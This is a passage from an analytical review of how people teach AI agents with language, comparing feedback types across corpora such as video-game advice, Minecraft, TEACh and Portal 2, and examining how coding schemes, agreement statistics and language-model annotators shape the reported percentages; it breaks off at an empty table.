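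The instructions probably raised the numbers as well, because they partly asked for the content that the researchers then counted. After a list of possible ways to win and lose, such as removing all objects of one color or running out of time, participants read that they would have to "describe the game to another participant who has not yet played". They had to spend at least 30 seconds on each description. They could choose their own words, and a bonus based on the reader's performance gave them a reason to be useful.

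These figures also do not measure how often people gave instructions, because the coding scheme has no category for policy, though the messages contain many instructions. One player wrote "Avoid touching the moving yellow square because they can kill you", which combines an instruction with the fact that justifies it. This sentence would have counted as policy in the chains, but here only its information about yellow squares counts.

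Some of what people wrote falls outside all four codes. One player advised readers to "take time to look for safe patterns", another compared an orange square to the Terminator, and another reported being left very confused. In a conference talk, Colas and colleagues showed a message about a game called Bees and Birds that contains the line "light green is your friend, free him and he will eat orange for you". The line combines a statement of dynamics, an instruction and a small story, and a human reader could easily use it.

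Small errors in wording could have large effects. In a game about combining objects, one player advised pushing all the blue squares into the orange ones, when the blue squares should have touched yellow. In a published message about Avoid George, a player recommends using the space bar "to turn the green squares back to purple", which is backwards because the player loses if every square turns purple. The 11% doesn't include omissions. In Plaque Attack, a game about defending bases, people often left out important rules they had discovered while playing.

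### What the advice changed

Human advice reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25. Colas and colleagues also measured the area under each person's learning curve, scaled from 0 to 1, which is higher for players who get further or progress faster. Advice from other people raised it by 0.12 after controlling for the game's difficulty (p = 0.0002). Advice from the program raised it by 0.15, not significantly more than human advice (p = 0.26). Because players were randomly assigned to receive advice, these results are much stronger evidence that messages help than the rise along the chains, where later players also earned a higher base payment and differed in other uncontrolled ways.

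The benefit was large in games whose rules were hard to guess, such as the one about combining objects. It was small in games that depended mainly on quick reactions, because a player who knew to shoot the pink squares still needed the skill to hit them.

Individual sentences in the advice changed the behavior they were about. In four of the games, players who had read a warning about a danger died from it 37% to 67% less often. Players who had read that they could create tools by combining objects discovered the essential combinations 43% to 83% faster. Both ranges include the program as well as people. False warnings changed behavior too. One person who read that the green squares in Avoid George were dangerous, when they are harmless, stayed away from them completely for the first three attempts, while other players touched them about five times on average. This is a single reader, but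 it shows how a false belief can persist, because someone who avoids the green squares never finds out that they are safe.

Longer messages helped more (p = 0.006), and so did messages with detailed information about how to win (p = 0.03). The result for length doesn't fit well with the zero in the earlier regression, perhaps because that number was rounded. The result for win conditions is more interesting because more than a third of writers left out how to win, which made it the most frequently missing of the three kinds of content. Some may never have found out, and others may have thought it was obvious by the time they finished playing.

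### Why there was no praise

Neither codebook has a category for praise or criticism of the reader, so neither study can provide a rate for evaluative feedback. The examples printed in the two papers contain none, because the reader hasn't done anything to evaluate yet. "Good job" would give someone about to play Zelda for the first time no information about the game.

The timing also rules out imperative feedback about the past, such as "You should have gone around the monster," because the reader hasn't met the monster yet. Writers can still give instructions for the future, but they have to guess which situations the reader will get into, so general statements work better than judgments of particular moves.

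So the 63% of episodes with evaluative feedback in the colored-shapes game can't reflect a fixed human preference for praise. It is less clear how much of the contrast arises because the video game advice writers didn't see the reader play, since the studies also differ in other ways. Teachers in the colored-shapes game wrote to the same person ten times and had only nine kinds of object to explain. The advice writers had to cover a whole set of rules in one message, and would have had little room for praise even if they had watched.

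People still made judgments, but about their own play or about a method. "Not sure, was unsuccessful" evaluates the writer's own play, and is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what the writer tried. A more helpful message, from a chain playing a simple collecting game, explains which colors to collect first, gives a worked example, and then adds "This works." The next player can act on that judgment without having seen anyone use the method.

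## Messages to a companion in Minecraft and to other simulated helpers

A few corpora record people talking to a helper while it works, when they can interrupt it, answer its questions or send it somewhere else. Commands are much more common in these corpora than in the colored-shapes game, where teachers could write only after the robot had stopped, or in the video game advice, whose writers never saw their readers play.

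### A character with a person behind it

*How Players Speak to an Intelligent Game Character Using Natural Language Messages* (Allison, Luger and Hofmann, 2018) analyzes 186 chat messages that 18 high school students sent to a character in the block-building game Minecraft. An earlier conference paper, *Spontaneous Interactions with a Virtually Embodied Intelligent Assistant in Minecraft* (Allison, Luger and Hofmann, 2017), describes the study's sessions.

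The students were 11 to 15 years old and had all played Minecraft before. Each spent five minutes building a model boat alone, then built two mazes with an assistant called help_bot. The facilitator introduced help_bot as a prototype AI that learned by watching people play. In fact, a researcher in another room was steering it according to a script, a method known as Wizard of Oz. No student gave any sign of suspecting this before the researchers revealed it.

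Under the script, help_bot followed the player, worked out whether they were building, digging, attacking or waiting, and did the same. In one maze it responded only to the player's actions in the game, while in the other it also responded to chat. Today a real language model can take the researcher's place. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied one as a co-builder in Minecraft.

The students chose how their mazes should look, so they were teaching their own preferences, whereas Sumers and colleagues assigned preferences to their teachers. Help_bot saw the same kind of view as a player and had to guess the student's plan. Both the student and Help_bot could dig and build, so a student who disliked a wall could knock it down without writing anything.

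### Five kinds of message, four kinds of action

Allison and colleagues identified nine ways in which students tried to interact with help_bot or teach it. Five of them used text:

| Kind of message | Example | How common | Closest type of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | "bring me the coal" | By far the most frequent | Imperative |
| Labeling | "this is a shelter" | A few students | Descriptive, in the broad sense |
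| Questioning | "are you lost?" | Several students | None |
| Encouraging | "well done" | Some students | Evaluative |
| Cancelling | "don't mine that" | After serious errors only | Imperative, with implied criticism |

The first frequency refers to messages, but "several" and "a few" refer to students, and one student could have asked many questions. These descriptions therefore show which kind of message was most common, but not how the others rank. The 186 messages average just over ten per student, but one student ignored help_bot and several barely interacted with it, so the more talkative students must have written well over ten each.

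Instructions ranged from "follow me" to "build a house". Some students wrote two-word phrases and others wrote full sentences with "please". A request such as "can you bring me some wood please" is phrased as a question, but students nearly always left out the question mark, though they usually included it when asking for information. Students gave all these instructions while help_bot could still carry them out, unlike "Top left would have been better".

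The study design also encouraged commands. Before the chat task, the facilitator told students that they could tell help_bot to bring them something or ask it to build something. Help_bot acted on an instruction only if it contained a reasonably clear verb and object, and it answered unclear ones with a question mark. Most students tried one or two complicated requests and went back to simple ones when those failed. The students chose their own words, but the study still comes closer to soliciting commands than the colored-shapes game does.

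Encouraging messages are the clearest match for evaluative feedback. In interviews, students said that messages such as "well done" and "thank you" were positive feedback meant to help the agent learn. But people also say "thank you" out of habit, and Allison and colleagues found that students' wording varied for reasons unrelated to help_bot's performance, including how much they treated the character as a person and how interested they were in it.

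Messages that cancel an action are harder to classify. One student asked help_bot to "get food", meaning fruit, and it attacked a cow. The student wrote "don't kill everything", which criticizes the attack, orders help_bot to stop, and sets a rule for its later actions.

Labels and questions fit the three types least well. One student told help_bot to "watch", built a simple hut, typed "this is a shelter", and then ordered it to build one. The label defines a word used in the next command. It is a statement about the task, so it is descriptive under the broad definition, but it doesn't express a preference or describe a rule of the game. Questions such as "do you have any wood?" don't teach anything, but the classifier from the colored-shapes game would still have put them in one of its three categories.

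The other four methods used the game controls:

- *Demonstrating*, the most frequent, meant doing what help_bot should do, such as laying the first blocks of a wall.
- *Correcting*, the second most frequent, usually meant undoing help_bot's recent work.
- *Prompting* meant using an object as a hint. Several students threw help_bot an axe so that it would cut wood.
- *Pointing* meant standing on a spot or looking at it, often while typing "here".

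Students expressed much of their criticism through actions instead of text. When help_bot dug a pit too deep, one student filled in the last blocks. Two students hit it. A count of text messages omits these actions, so it makes the students look less critical than they were. It also omits their demonstrations, which, like commands, indicate what the helper should do.

### Eleven thousand instructions and 46 criticisms

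TEACh, a much larger corpus for which exact counts are available, contains over 3,000 text conversations between pairs of people about household chores in a simulated home. One person, the Commander, knew the task, such as making coffee or preparing breakfast. The other, the Follower, did the task as the robot but had to learn what it was through the chat. Either could write at any time.

Gella, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dialog Acts for Task-Driven Embodied Agents*, had annotators label all 39,500 utterances using a set of 18 *dialog acts*, the functions an utterance can have in a conversation. The annotators split 7% of the utterances into parts and labeled each part separately. On a sample of 235 utterances, two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

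The paper gives the total for each label and the percentage from each speaker. Multiplying them shows what the Commanders' side of the conversations consisted of:

| Label | Example | Approximate number from Commanders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "fill the mug with coffee" | 10,950 | 43% |
| Object locations and details | "knife is behind the sink" | 6,900 | 27% |
| Other information | "Mug is already clean" | 1,020 | 4% |
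| Positive feedback | "great job" | 2,670 | 10% |
| Negative feedback | "that is not correct" | 44 | 0.2% |
| Acknowledgment | "perfect" | 1,590 | 6% |
| Greeting | "hello" | 1,130 | 4% |
| All other labels | "Yes" | 1,360 | 5% |

In the household conversations, instructions outnumber positive and negative feedback combined by about four to one. The colored-shapes game showed the reverse pattern, with evaluative feedback in ten times as many episodes as imperative feedback. The household figure counts utterances and the game figure counts episodes, but that difference can't explain the reversal. Nearly every household conversation must have contained an instruction, since the Follower didn't know the task, while the 2,745 instances of praise could have appeared in at most about nine out of ten conversations.

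Some messages labeled as acknowledgments are probably praise, because "perfect" can mean either "I see" or "well done". Counting every acknowledgment from a Commander as evaluative would raise the evaluative share from about 11% to 17%, still far below the share of instructions.

The information about knives and mugs is descriptive only in the broad sense, because it concerns the state of the kitchen rather than what the Commander likes. None of the 18 labels is specifically for preferences. A Commander who wanted coffee asked for it, and the annotators counted the request as an instruction.

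The number of instructions also depends on how finely the Commander divided the task. The original paper on the corpus, *TEACh* (2021), describes one session in which the Commander just asks for coffee and another in which the Commander gives much smaller instructions and waits for the Follower to finish each one. The second Commander adds many more instructions to the total without necessarily conveying more about what they want.

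Two-way talk lets the helper ask for commands. Followers asked what to do, or whether there was anything else to do, about 4,500 times. If each request had drawn exactly one instruction, about two-fifths of the Commanders' instructions would have been replies. This is only a rough estimate, since some requests may have gone unanswered and others may have drawn several instructions, but it suggests that the Followers' questions prompted a good part of the commands. Followers asked where objects were another 2,000 times, which must have increased the number of descriptions too.

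Followers may have made mistakes more often than the comment counts suggest (46 negative, against 2,745 positive), because a Commander who sees the Follower pick up the wrong thing can respond by naming the right one. *TEACh* includes a session in which the Commander does this with a box of tissues. The correction implies criticism, and it is more useful than "that is not correct" because the Follower can act on it immediately. Like "don't mine that" in Minecraft, it is phrased as a command. Live conversation seems to increase the share of commands partly because people give commands in place of complaints.

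About a sixth of what the Commanders wrote has labels that fit none of the three feedback types, including the greetings, most of the acknowledgments, and remarks about the software. But some of these messages are useful in context. If the Follower asks "Should I clean the cup?" and the Commander replies "Yes", the answer works as an instruction, although "Yes" alone could just as easily be praise or small talk.

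### A command that contains a preference

Customers in a flight-booking game often gave a command and a description in the same few words. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, paired Mechanical Turk workers as customers and assistants. Each customer was assigned preferences about airlines, prices, stops and other features. Both players saw three flights, but only the assistant could book one. After the first round, the assistant could either guess which flight the customer preferred or take a small penalty to ask for another message. The penalty for a wrong guess was five times as large.

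Customers sent 2,568 messages in 813 games of six rounds, so they wrote in only about half the rounds. "I like the flight that is $64" identifies one flight on the screen and may not help much in the next round. "Anything but american" is also a request, but it excludes an airline from every future booking. "One stop that is short" picks out a flight and reveals part of a general preference. Lin and colleagues describe many of the messages as this kind of mixture but give no counts by type. The annotators of the household corpus would probably have labeled all three as instructions, so a high share of commands doesn't necessarily mean that people say little about what they value.

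### The same speakers before and after

Household chores differ from the colored-shapes game in more than timing. For example, the Follower has to learn what the task is, while the learner in the colored-shapes game knows that the aim is to collect valuable objects. A comparison within the same conversations avoids this problem. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 pairs of strangers playing Portal 2, a puzzle game in which players shoot linked openings onto walls and other surfaces and move themselves and objects through them. Both players could act, and neither was the teacher. Some had played before, but otherwise the partners started each puzzle with roughly the same knowledge. They talked over a voice link and produced 24,500 utterances in about eleven and a half hours.

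The researchers compared what players said in the 50 seconds before and after they completed a task. On the five hardest tasks, the share of directives, such as "step on the box", fell by 56% after completion, and the share of offers and suggestions fell by 38%. Confirmations, such as "Cube acquired", rose by 83%, and expressives, which were often laughter or celebration, rose by 88%. On the five easiest tasks the changes were smaller, and no category fell by as much as 30%. Players could do those tasks alone in a few seconds, so they had little to coordinate.

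Here people still shift from commands to reactions once the task is over, even though the people, the puzzle and the voice link stay the same. This is probably because nobody needs to be told to stand on the button when the door is open. Teachers in the colored-shapes game could write only during the equivalent of those last 50 seconds.

The match with the three types is loose, since a laugh may be about the game and not the partner's performance. The labels are also unreliable. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o assigned them, and its average agreement with the human annotators on this set of labels was only 0.28 on the kappa scale, compared with 0.58 among the humans. Random errors would tend to make the change look smaller than it was. But GPT-4o also read the preceding dialogue, so it may have been more likely to label a remark as celebration when the players had just solved something.

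The share of commands in live talk varies between speakers. In one session, directives made up 19.8% of one player's utterances and 2.5% of the partner's, and the first player talked for almost 21 minutes while the partner talked for three and a half. Most pairs were more balanced. Even the dominant player in that session used a smaller share of commands than the average Commander in the household corpus. The two labeling schemes differ, but such a gap is to be expected if only one person knows the task and only the other carries it out.

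Portal 2 players also said many things that a learner should not treat as feedback. GPT-4o tagged 843 utterances as chat unrelated to the game and 532 as requests for clarification. It also found 1,922 in which speakers corrected themselves. In one of these, the speaker named a yellow portal and then changed it to a red one, so an agent that acted on the first half of the sentence would have used the wrong portal.

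### Live talk with only two words

People who speak while the learner moves give commands only if they are free to do so. Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, recruited 28 people to work in pairs. The teacher in each pair saw a grid on which a robot had to carry a nut to a squirrel and avoid three bombs. The teacher believed that an artificial agent was listening, but the other participant was steering the robot and could see only a bare grid. The robot took a step every 1.25 seconds, and the teacher was allowed to say only "yes" and "no".

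All of this feedback is evaluative in its wording, because the researchers limited it to "yes" and "no". As a group, the 14 teachers said "yes" significantly more often than "no", and the difference was also significant for five of them individually. For 13 of the 14, loudness and energy differed significantly between the two words, and "no" was generally louder.

Some of those words may have been meant as commands, like some of the rewards in Thomaz and Breazeal's cake-baking experiment. A teacher who shouts "no" as the robot approaches a bomb probably wants it to turn around, but the transcript records only a negative judgment.

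## Where labels become uncertain and percentages stop being comparable

A shouted "no" may be a judgment or a command, and researchers have to decide which before they can count it. They made such decisions differently in each corpus. Imperatives appeared in 6% of episodes in the colored-shapes game, while instructions made up 43% of the Commanders' utterances in the household conversations. Part of that gap comes from differences in coding rather than in how people taught.

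### What a sentence looks like and what it does

"Top left would have been better" is grammatically a statement, but Sumers and colleagues count it as imperative feedback. Tomlin and colleagues avoided this choice by labeling the form and function of each Portal 2 utterance separately. Their four annotators agreed more on form (an average kappa of 0.72) than on function (0.58). When the annotators could also watch and hear the game, agreement on form stayed the same and agreement on function fell to 0.56. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that extra context may make more readings possible instead of ruling some out.

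Even the corpus's labels for form aren't purely grammatical. One example of an imperative is "You might want to put your blue portal a little higher", which is grammatically a statement. Among the labels for function, "You might want to stand on that button while I go through" is labelled an offer, and only blunter wording such as "Press the switch now" is labelled a directive. Polite players therefore have fewer utterances labelled as directives than blunt players who want the same thing.

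Two other papers do not separate commands from suggestions. *DigitalCoach* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) recorded experts coaching novices in programs such as Excel and Blender, and merged commands and suggestions into one label. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) labeled what remote instructors said while guiding people through physical tasks such as making coffee. Under its guidelines, words like "should", "can" and "might want to" do not decide the label.

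The schemes could count and label the message "pink is good, but go for the squares next time!" very differently. Sumers and colleagues would split it at the comma and presumably count both halves as descriptive. Under the codebook in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, the whole sentence would be one policy statement, since it says what to do. For Zhao and colleagues, the label would depend on what the learner had just done. If the learner had collected pink circles and missed the squares, the message would both approve and correct, and their rules give correction priority, so it would be labelled a correction.

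"Pink circles" has no verb, so its grammar doesn't show whether it is a description or an instruction. In the colored-shapes game it counts as descriptive because it names features. It would probably count as an instruction in *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), where instructions give part of a policy and descriptions give information about the reward function. The learner in that paper picks mushrooms. An instruction names one of nine actions, such as taking the spotted red mushroom, and a description gives the value of a single feature, such as blue being worth −2. "Pink circles" combines two features, as "spotted red" does. The label changes because choosing a kind of object is an action in the mushroom task, while an action in the colored-shapes game also includes choosing a corner. In the video game codebook, a similar fragment, "Red, Orange, pink,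 green", is in the category for ignorance and leftovers.

"Remove all blue squares to win" comes from one of the video games and is classed in its codebook as concrete policy that mentions winning. Colas and colleagues had no category for policy and would count it as information about how to win. Sumers and colleagues would presumably call it descriptive, since it is about blue squares in general. Rewording it as "You win when all the blue squares are gone" would give the player the same information, but would probably move it from policy to dynamics in the first scheme and leave its label unchanged in the other two.

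"Don't touch red" is a command about a color, so it counts as policy in the video game codebook and as descriptive for Sumers and colleagues. Instructions in the mushroom task can only name something to take, so a teacher there would have to say that red has a negative value. For Zhao and colleagues, the label depends mostly on timing. The sentence resembles their advice example, "Be careful not to add too much salt", if the teacher says it in advance, but it is a correction if the learner is already reaching for red. In the Minecraft study by Allison and colleagues, that correction would be a cancelling message.

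### Ten utterances, four sets of percentages

Coders also have to decide how much text should receive a label. Suppose a teacher in the colored-shapes game writes six messages over four episodes. (The messages are invented.)

| Episode | Message | Types, splitting at punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Pink is good, yellow is bad, squares count most." | Descriptive, descriptive, descriptive |
| 2 | "Good, top left would have been better." | Evaluative, imperative |
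| 2 | "Yellow is bad." | Descriptive |
| 3 | "Great! Well done!" | Evaluative, evaluative |
| 4 | "Nice." | Evaluative |
| 4 | "Perfect." | Evaluative |

Splitting at punctuation gives ten utterances: five evaluative, four descriptive and one imperative. The same text also makes seven sentences, six messages or four episodes. If a larger unit counts toward every type it contains, the percentages are:

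| Unit | Evaluative | Descriptive | Imperative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuated piece (10) | 50% | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Sentence (7) | 71% | 29% | 14% | 114% |
| Message (6) | 67% | 33% | 17% | 117% |
| Episode (4) | 75% | 50% | 25% | 150% |

The teacher's one imperative makes up between a tenth and a quarter of the total, depending on how the feedback is counted. The descriptive share falls and then rises because the first message puts three descriptions in one sentence, while the praise is spread out. Since these shares depend on how the teacher grouped the remarks, no simple factor can convert them, and researchers have to go back to the text and count again.

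All four units occur in the corpora. Sumers and colleagues labeled pieces of text split at punctuation but reported results by episode. The study of the chains of players used sentences, and Colas and colleagues used whole messages. Gella and colleagues mostly labeled whole chat utterances.

Speech has no punctuation until a transcriber adds it. Tomlin and colleagues use nearly the same rules as Chen and colleagues. Both split after a pause of two seconds and judge shorter pauses by intonation and meaning. But Tomlin and colleagues split when in doubt, while Chen and colleagues generally merge if the pause is short and nothing has changed on the screen.

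Both also tell transcribers to merge neighboring stretches of speech that would be hard to assign different functions. "Great, well done" would tend to stay together, while "Great, now click Sketch" is easier to split. Transcribers therefore consider labels before labeling starts, and repeated praise yields fewer units. Under the punctuation rule for the colored-shapes game, "Great, well done" would count as two units.

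Zhao and colleagues start from a speaker's whole contribution, rejoin fragments that software or transcript cleaning had separated, and split only where the functions are clearly different. In one of their two collections of recordings, rejoining fragments only reduced the number of instructor utterances from 2,736 to 2,731. Without a recount like this one, there is no way to tell whether a difference in rules is harmless.

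### One label, several labels, or the first that fits

A unit that contains both praise and advice can receive two labels, or just one chosen by a rule. Chen and colleagues told the language model that labeled their corpus to choose all the labels that applied. When an utterance can have several labels, a percentage is ambiguous because it can be a share of utterances or a share of labels.

They report that direct instruction followed confirmation 1,026 times, or 5.71% of all pairs of consecutive labels, which implies about 18,000 pairs. There were 14,973 coach utterances, so each seems to have received about 1.2 labels on average. The percentages for the coaching methods add up to roughly 100%, so they are probably shares of labels rather than utterances. If so, direct instruction, listed at 31%, would occur in about 37% of utterances.

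Zhao and colleagues allow each instructor utterance only one of 13 labels. If several fit, annotators go through the labels in a fixed order and stop at the first match:

1. Filler or self-repair
2. Other talk, such as managing the recording
3. Requests to improve the picture or sound
4. Questions to the user
5. Corrections
6. Reassurance
7. Approval
8. Answers
9. Optional or cautionary advice
10. Instructions
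11. Pacing, such as "Keep going"
12. Backchannels, such as "Mm-hm" while the user is still talking or acting
13. Acknowledgments

Zhao and colleagues rank instructions tenth in priority, so an utterance that could also be a correction, an answer or advice gets that label instead. "Grind it for about twenty seconds" is an instruction if the instructor volunteers it, but an answer if the user has just asked how long to grind. This rule keeps the count of instructions low. The video game codebook does the opposite and gives policy priority over dynamics, which keeps the count high.

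The effect could be large. In the household conversations, perhaps two-fifths of the Commanders' instructions were replies to a Follower who had asked what to do. Under Zhao and colleagues' rules, all of those would be labelled as answers, even though the Commander's words and the Follower's next action would be the same.

The priority rule may also affect comparisons between the study's two collections, WTaG and HoloAssist. HoloAssist had a higher proportion of instructions, and WTaG had more answers, approvals and corrections. Users in WTaG had a recipe and worked more independently. Among the instructor remarks that users needed, 66.1% in WTaG responded to something the user had said, compared with 31.4% in HoloAssist. Instructors in HoloAssist probably did take charge more, but the rule also labels more of the same guidance as answers when users ask more questions.

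A fixed order leads different annotators to resolve mixed utterances in the same way, which makes the labels more consistent but no more comparable with those from other studies.

### What a good score can hide

After all these decisions, the coder may still get the label wrong. The following invented results for 1,000 utterances produce the same weighted F1 as the colored-shapes classifier, .86:

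| Correct label | Classified as evaluative | Classified as descriptive | Classified as imperative | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative (600) | 550 | 47 | 3 | .92 |
| Descriptive (340) | 32 | 304 | 4 | .84 |
| Imperative (60) | 15 | 30 | 15 | .37 |

The weighted F1 is .60 × .92 + .34 × .84 + .06 × .37, or about .86. But this classifier finds only 15 of the 60 imperatives. It labels 22 utterances as imperative in total, so a researcher using it would report 2.2% when the true share is 6%. The macro F1 is .71, which better reflects the weak performance on imperatives because it gives each type equal weight.

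Sumers and colleagues' own classifier may have done better on imperatives, but they probably had few labeled examples. If about 6% of the 685 labeled utterances were imperatives, there were only about 41. Even if imperatives were scored separately, the measured share that the classifier found could easily be off by a dozen percentage points by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by luck:

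kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Multiplying the two coders' shares for each category and adding up the products gives the chance agreement. In the invented example, the correct labels are 60%, 34% and 6%, and the classifier's are 59.7%, 38.1% and 2.2%, so the chance agreement is 0.49. The observed agreement is 0.869, so kappa is (0.869 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.74. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected from guessing common types, but it doesn't give rare types extra weight, so the classifier reaches a value most researchers would accept while missing three-quarters of the imperatives.

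*OnCoCo 1.0* (2025), a study of online counseling messages, shows the same pattern in real data. The best model reached a kappa of 0.88 with human experts, but a macro F1 of only 0.72 across 66 categories. The paper attributes the lower figure largely to rare categories. To estimate how often people give a rare kind of feedback, a reader needs the precision and recall for that kind and the number of examples used to calculate them.

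### The missing seventh category

For the video game advice labels, GPT-3 had an accuracy of 78.5% and a kappa of 0.75. The kappa formula then gives a chance agreement of 0.14, or between about 0.12 and 0.16 if kappa was rounded.

That level of chance agreement is too low for the five categories in the main analysis. Chance agreement would be 0.20 if GPT-3 and the human coders used all five equally often, and higher if both used some categories more than others. Even if their proportions differed as much as they could with 78.5% agreement, the minimum would fall only to about 0.18. The actual categories were far from equal in size, since most sentences were either concrete dynamics or concrete policy.

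The paper gives the two figures in a footnote about the four separate tags but doesn't specify which labels they cover. Neither figure fits any one tag. Chance agreement would be at least about 0.5 for dynamics and policy, which had two options each, and at least about a third for abstractness and valence, which had three.

A chance agreement of 0.14 requires about seven equally common categories, or more than seven unequal ones. The four tags have 36 possible combinations, which could account for this. GPT-3's labels were therefore most likely counted as correct only when the whole combination was right. If so, its accuracy on the five categories in the main analysis would be at least 78.5%, because any sentence with all its tags right also falls in the right category. If the two figures measure something else, the accuracy on the five categories is unknown.

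Chance agreement can be high even when there are many labels. In *Understanding Clinical Cognitive Dialogues Using Large Language Models* (2026), three annotators chose among 56 labels for what people said during memory and thinking assessments. They agreed 71.42% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was only .457. If 71.42% is the average for pairs of annotators, chance agreement was about 0.47, which suggests that one label covered around two-thirds of the utterances. Kappa for individual labels ranged from .858 for negative answers to .203 for defending or explaining. The assessments weren't lessons, but explanations are one form of descriptive feedback, so counts of it may also be unreliable.

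Merging labels can also change kappa substantially. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) compared a language model's labels for 85 sentences with one author's. Kappa was 0.53 with 51 categories and 0.88 when the same labels were merged into five. Most of the disagreements must have been between closely related categories. They matter only if the research question depends on telling those categories apart.

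### Language models as coders

Language models now do much of this labeling, and their agreement with human annotators depends heavily on the scheme. On the Portal 2 corpus, GPT-4o's average kappa with the annotators was 0.52 for form and 0.28 for function. It reached 0.69 to 0.75 in *Bridging Talk and Thought* (2026), a study of people solving problems together. In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025), it reached 0.822 and 0.769 against two people who labeled 105 turns using a new scheme.

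Human agreement differed in the same direction as GPT-4o's scores. It was 0.58 for function in Portal 2, 0.72 to 0.85 in the problem-solving study, and 0.844 for the new scheme. GPT-4o seems to do well where people find the categories clear, so a poor score may be a reason to rewrite the definitions before changing the model.

In the test closest to teaching feedback, Chen and colleagues used the newer GPT-5.4 to label computer coaching. It reached an F1 of 0.83 for coaching methods such as direct instruction, confirmation and explanation, which looks about as good as the old colored-shapes classifier. Its average kappa with the three human annotators was 0.66, compared with 0.76 among the annotators themselves. The comparison used only 133 utterances, so there can't have been many examples of the rarer methods.

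Breaking the labeling decision into smaller ones can help. *EduBehaviors* (2026) had models judge whether specific assertions were true of each thing a teacher said, then predicted the final label from those judgments. The best model, Claude Opus 5, reached a kappa of 0.756, compared with 0.58 with direct prompting for the label. Five annotator models often disagreed about individual assertions (the median agreement was 0.52), but all five beat direct prompting. The intermediate judgments also let a researcher see why an utterance received its label.

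A model can also label the same utterance differently from one run to the next. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used Gemini to sort 34,882 utterances by AI agents playing a deduction game into five categories, and ran it three times. All three labels matched for only 40.9% of the utterances, and two of three matched for another 58.8%. These figures imply that any two runs agreed about 60% of the time on average, though the paper calls this high overall consistency. Gemini's labels matched those of human coders on 72% of a sample of 50 utterances, so its agreement with people was at least as high as the agreement between its own runs. Taking the majority label from several runs would make the labels more stable. A paper that reports a percentage from a single run should also report the percentages from a few repeats.

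### Matching the schemes

The table below matches labels by what they cover. A dash means a scheme has no counterpart. Many matches are partial. Most rows include "instruction" or a near equivalent, but the boundaries differ.

The largest gap is in labels for preferences. Most schemes outside Sumers and colleagues' work have no label specifically for what the teacher values, because their teachers were mainly explaining a task. So a low share of preference statements in those corpora doesn't mean that people rarely make them.

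In the Portal 2 corpus, the functional label "expressive" explicitly excludes evaluative remarks such as "great job", which fall under a separate set of labels for type of information. The rise in expressives after players completed a task therefore does not show that praise increased.

| Scheme | Evaluative | Imperative | Descriptive: what is valuable | Descriptive: how things work | Outside the three types |
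|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumers and colleagues, colored shapes | Evaluative | Imperative | Descriptive | Descriptive, but hardly needed in the game | — |
| *How to talk so AI will learn* | — | Instruction | Description | — | — |
| *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* | — | Policy | Partly policy; winning and losing tags | Dynamics | Ignorance or experience |
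| Colas and colleagues | — | — | How to win; how to lose | Dynamics | Incorrect information |
| Allison and colleagues | Encouraging | Instructing; cancelling | — | Labeling | Questioning |
| Gella and colleagues | Positive and negative feedback | Instruction | — | Object locations; other information | Greetings; acknowledgments; others |
| Tomlin and colleagues | Affective evaluation, in a separate set of labels | Directive; offer | — | Assertion; justification; speculation | Requests; commitments; others |
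| Chen and colleagues | Confirmation; partly diagnosis | Direct instruction; plan | Partly opinion, in a separate set of labels | Explanation; tip; partly diagnosis | Questions that prompt the learner; irrelevant talk |
| Zhao and colleagues | Approval; partly correction | Instruction; advice; partly correction and answer | — | Partly answer | Questions; reassurance; pacing; backchannels; others |

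## Why teachers switch between judging, instructing and describing

Differences in coding can't explain everything, because teachers in the colored-shapes game moved from describing to judging within ten rounds, and one classifier labeled all their messages. Something about their situation must have changed what they wrote, perhaps how well the learner was doing, how far a message had to generalize, what the teacher could see, or how hard an action was to put into words. Several experiments have each varied one of these factors.

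### One patch of mushrooms or four

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers and colleagues examine how far a message has to generalize. A guide advises a tourist who is about to pick mushrooms. The mushrooms come in nine kinds, one for each combination of three colors and three textures. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, while red and solid make no difference. The tourist picks one mushroom from each patch. A patch contains three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches.

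The guide sees only the first patch and sends one message, which either names a kind to take or gives the value of one color or texture. The *horizon*, written H, is the number of decisions the tourist will make after hearing the message, including the one at the first patch. A helpful guide picks the message with the highest utility:

utility = (1/H) × present reward + (1 − 1/H) × future reward

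The present reward is what the tourist can expect to earn in the visible patch after hearing the message. The future reward is the average over all the patches the tourist might visit later. If H is 1, only the visible patch matters. If H is 4, the visible patch counts for a quarter of the total and the unseen patches for the rest.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a spotted blue one worth −1. The patch is invented, but the values come from the paper. To simplify the arithmetic, assume the tourist always picks the mushroom that looks best, though the paper's tourist occasionally doesn't. The instruction "Take the spotted red one" earns the tourist 1 now. Later, it helps only in the third of patches that contain a spotted red mushroom. In the other patches, the tourist picks at random from the other eight kinds, which are worth −1/8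 on average. The average future reward is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1/8), or 0.25.

"Green is +2" doesn't help in this patch, so the tourist picks at random and earns −1/3 on average. But 64 of the 84 patches contain something green, and green mushrooms are worth 2 on average. In the other 20, a random pick averages −1. The future reward is therefore (64 × 2 − 20) / 84, or about 1.29. "Blue is −2" falls in between, because it rules out one of the three mushrooms now and is useful again later.

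| Message | Present reward | Future reward | Utility at H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
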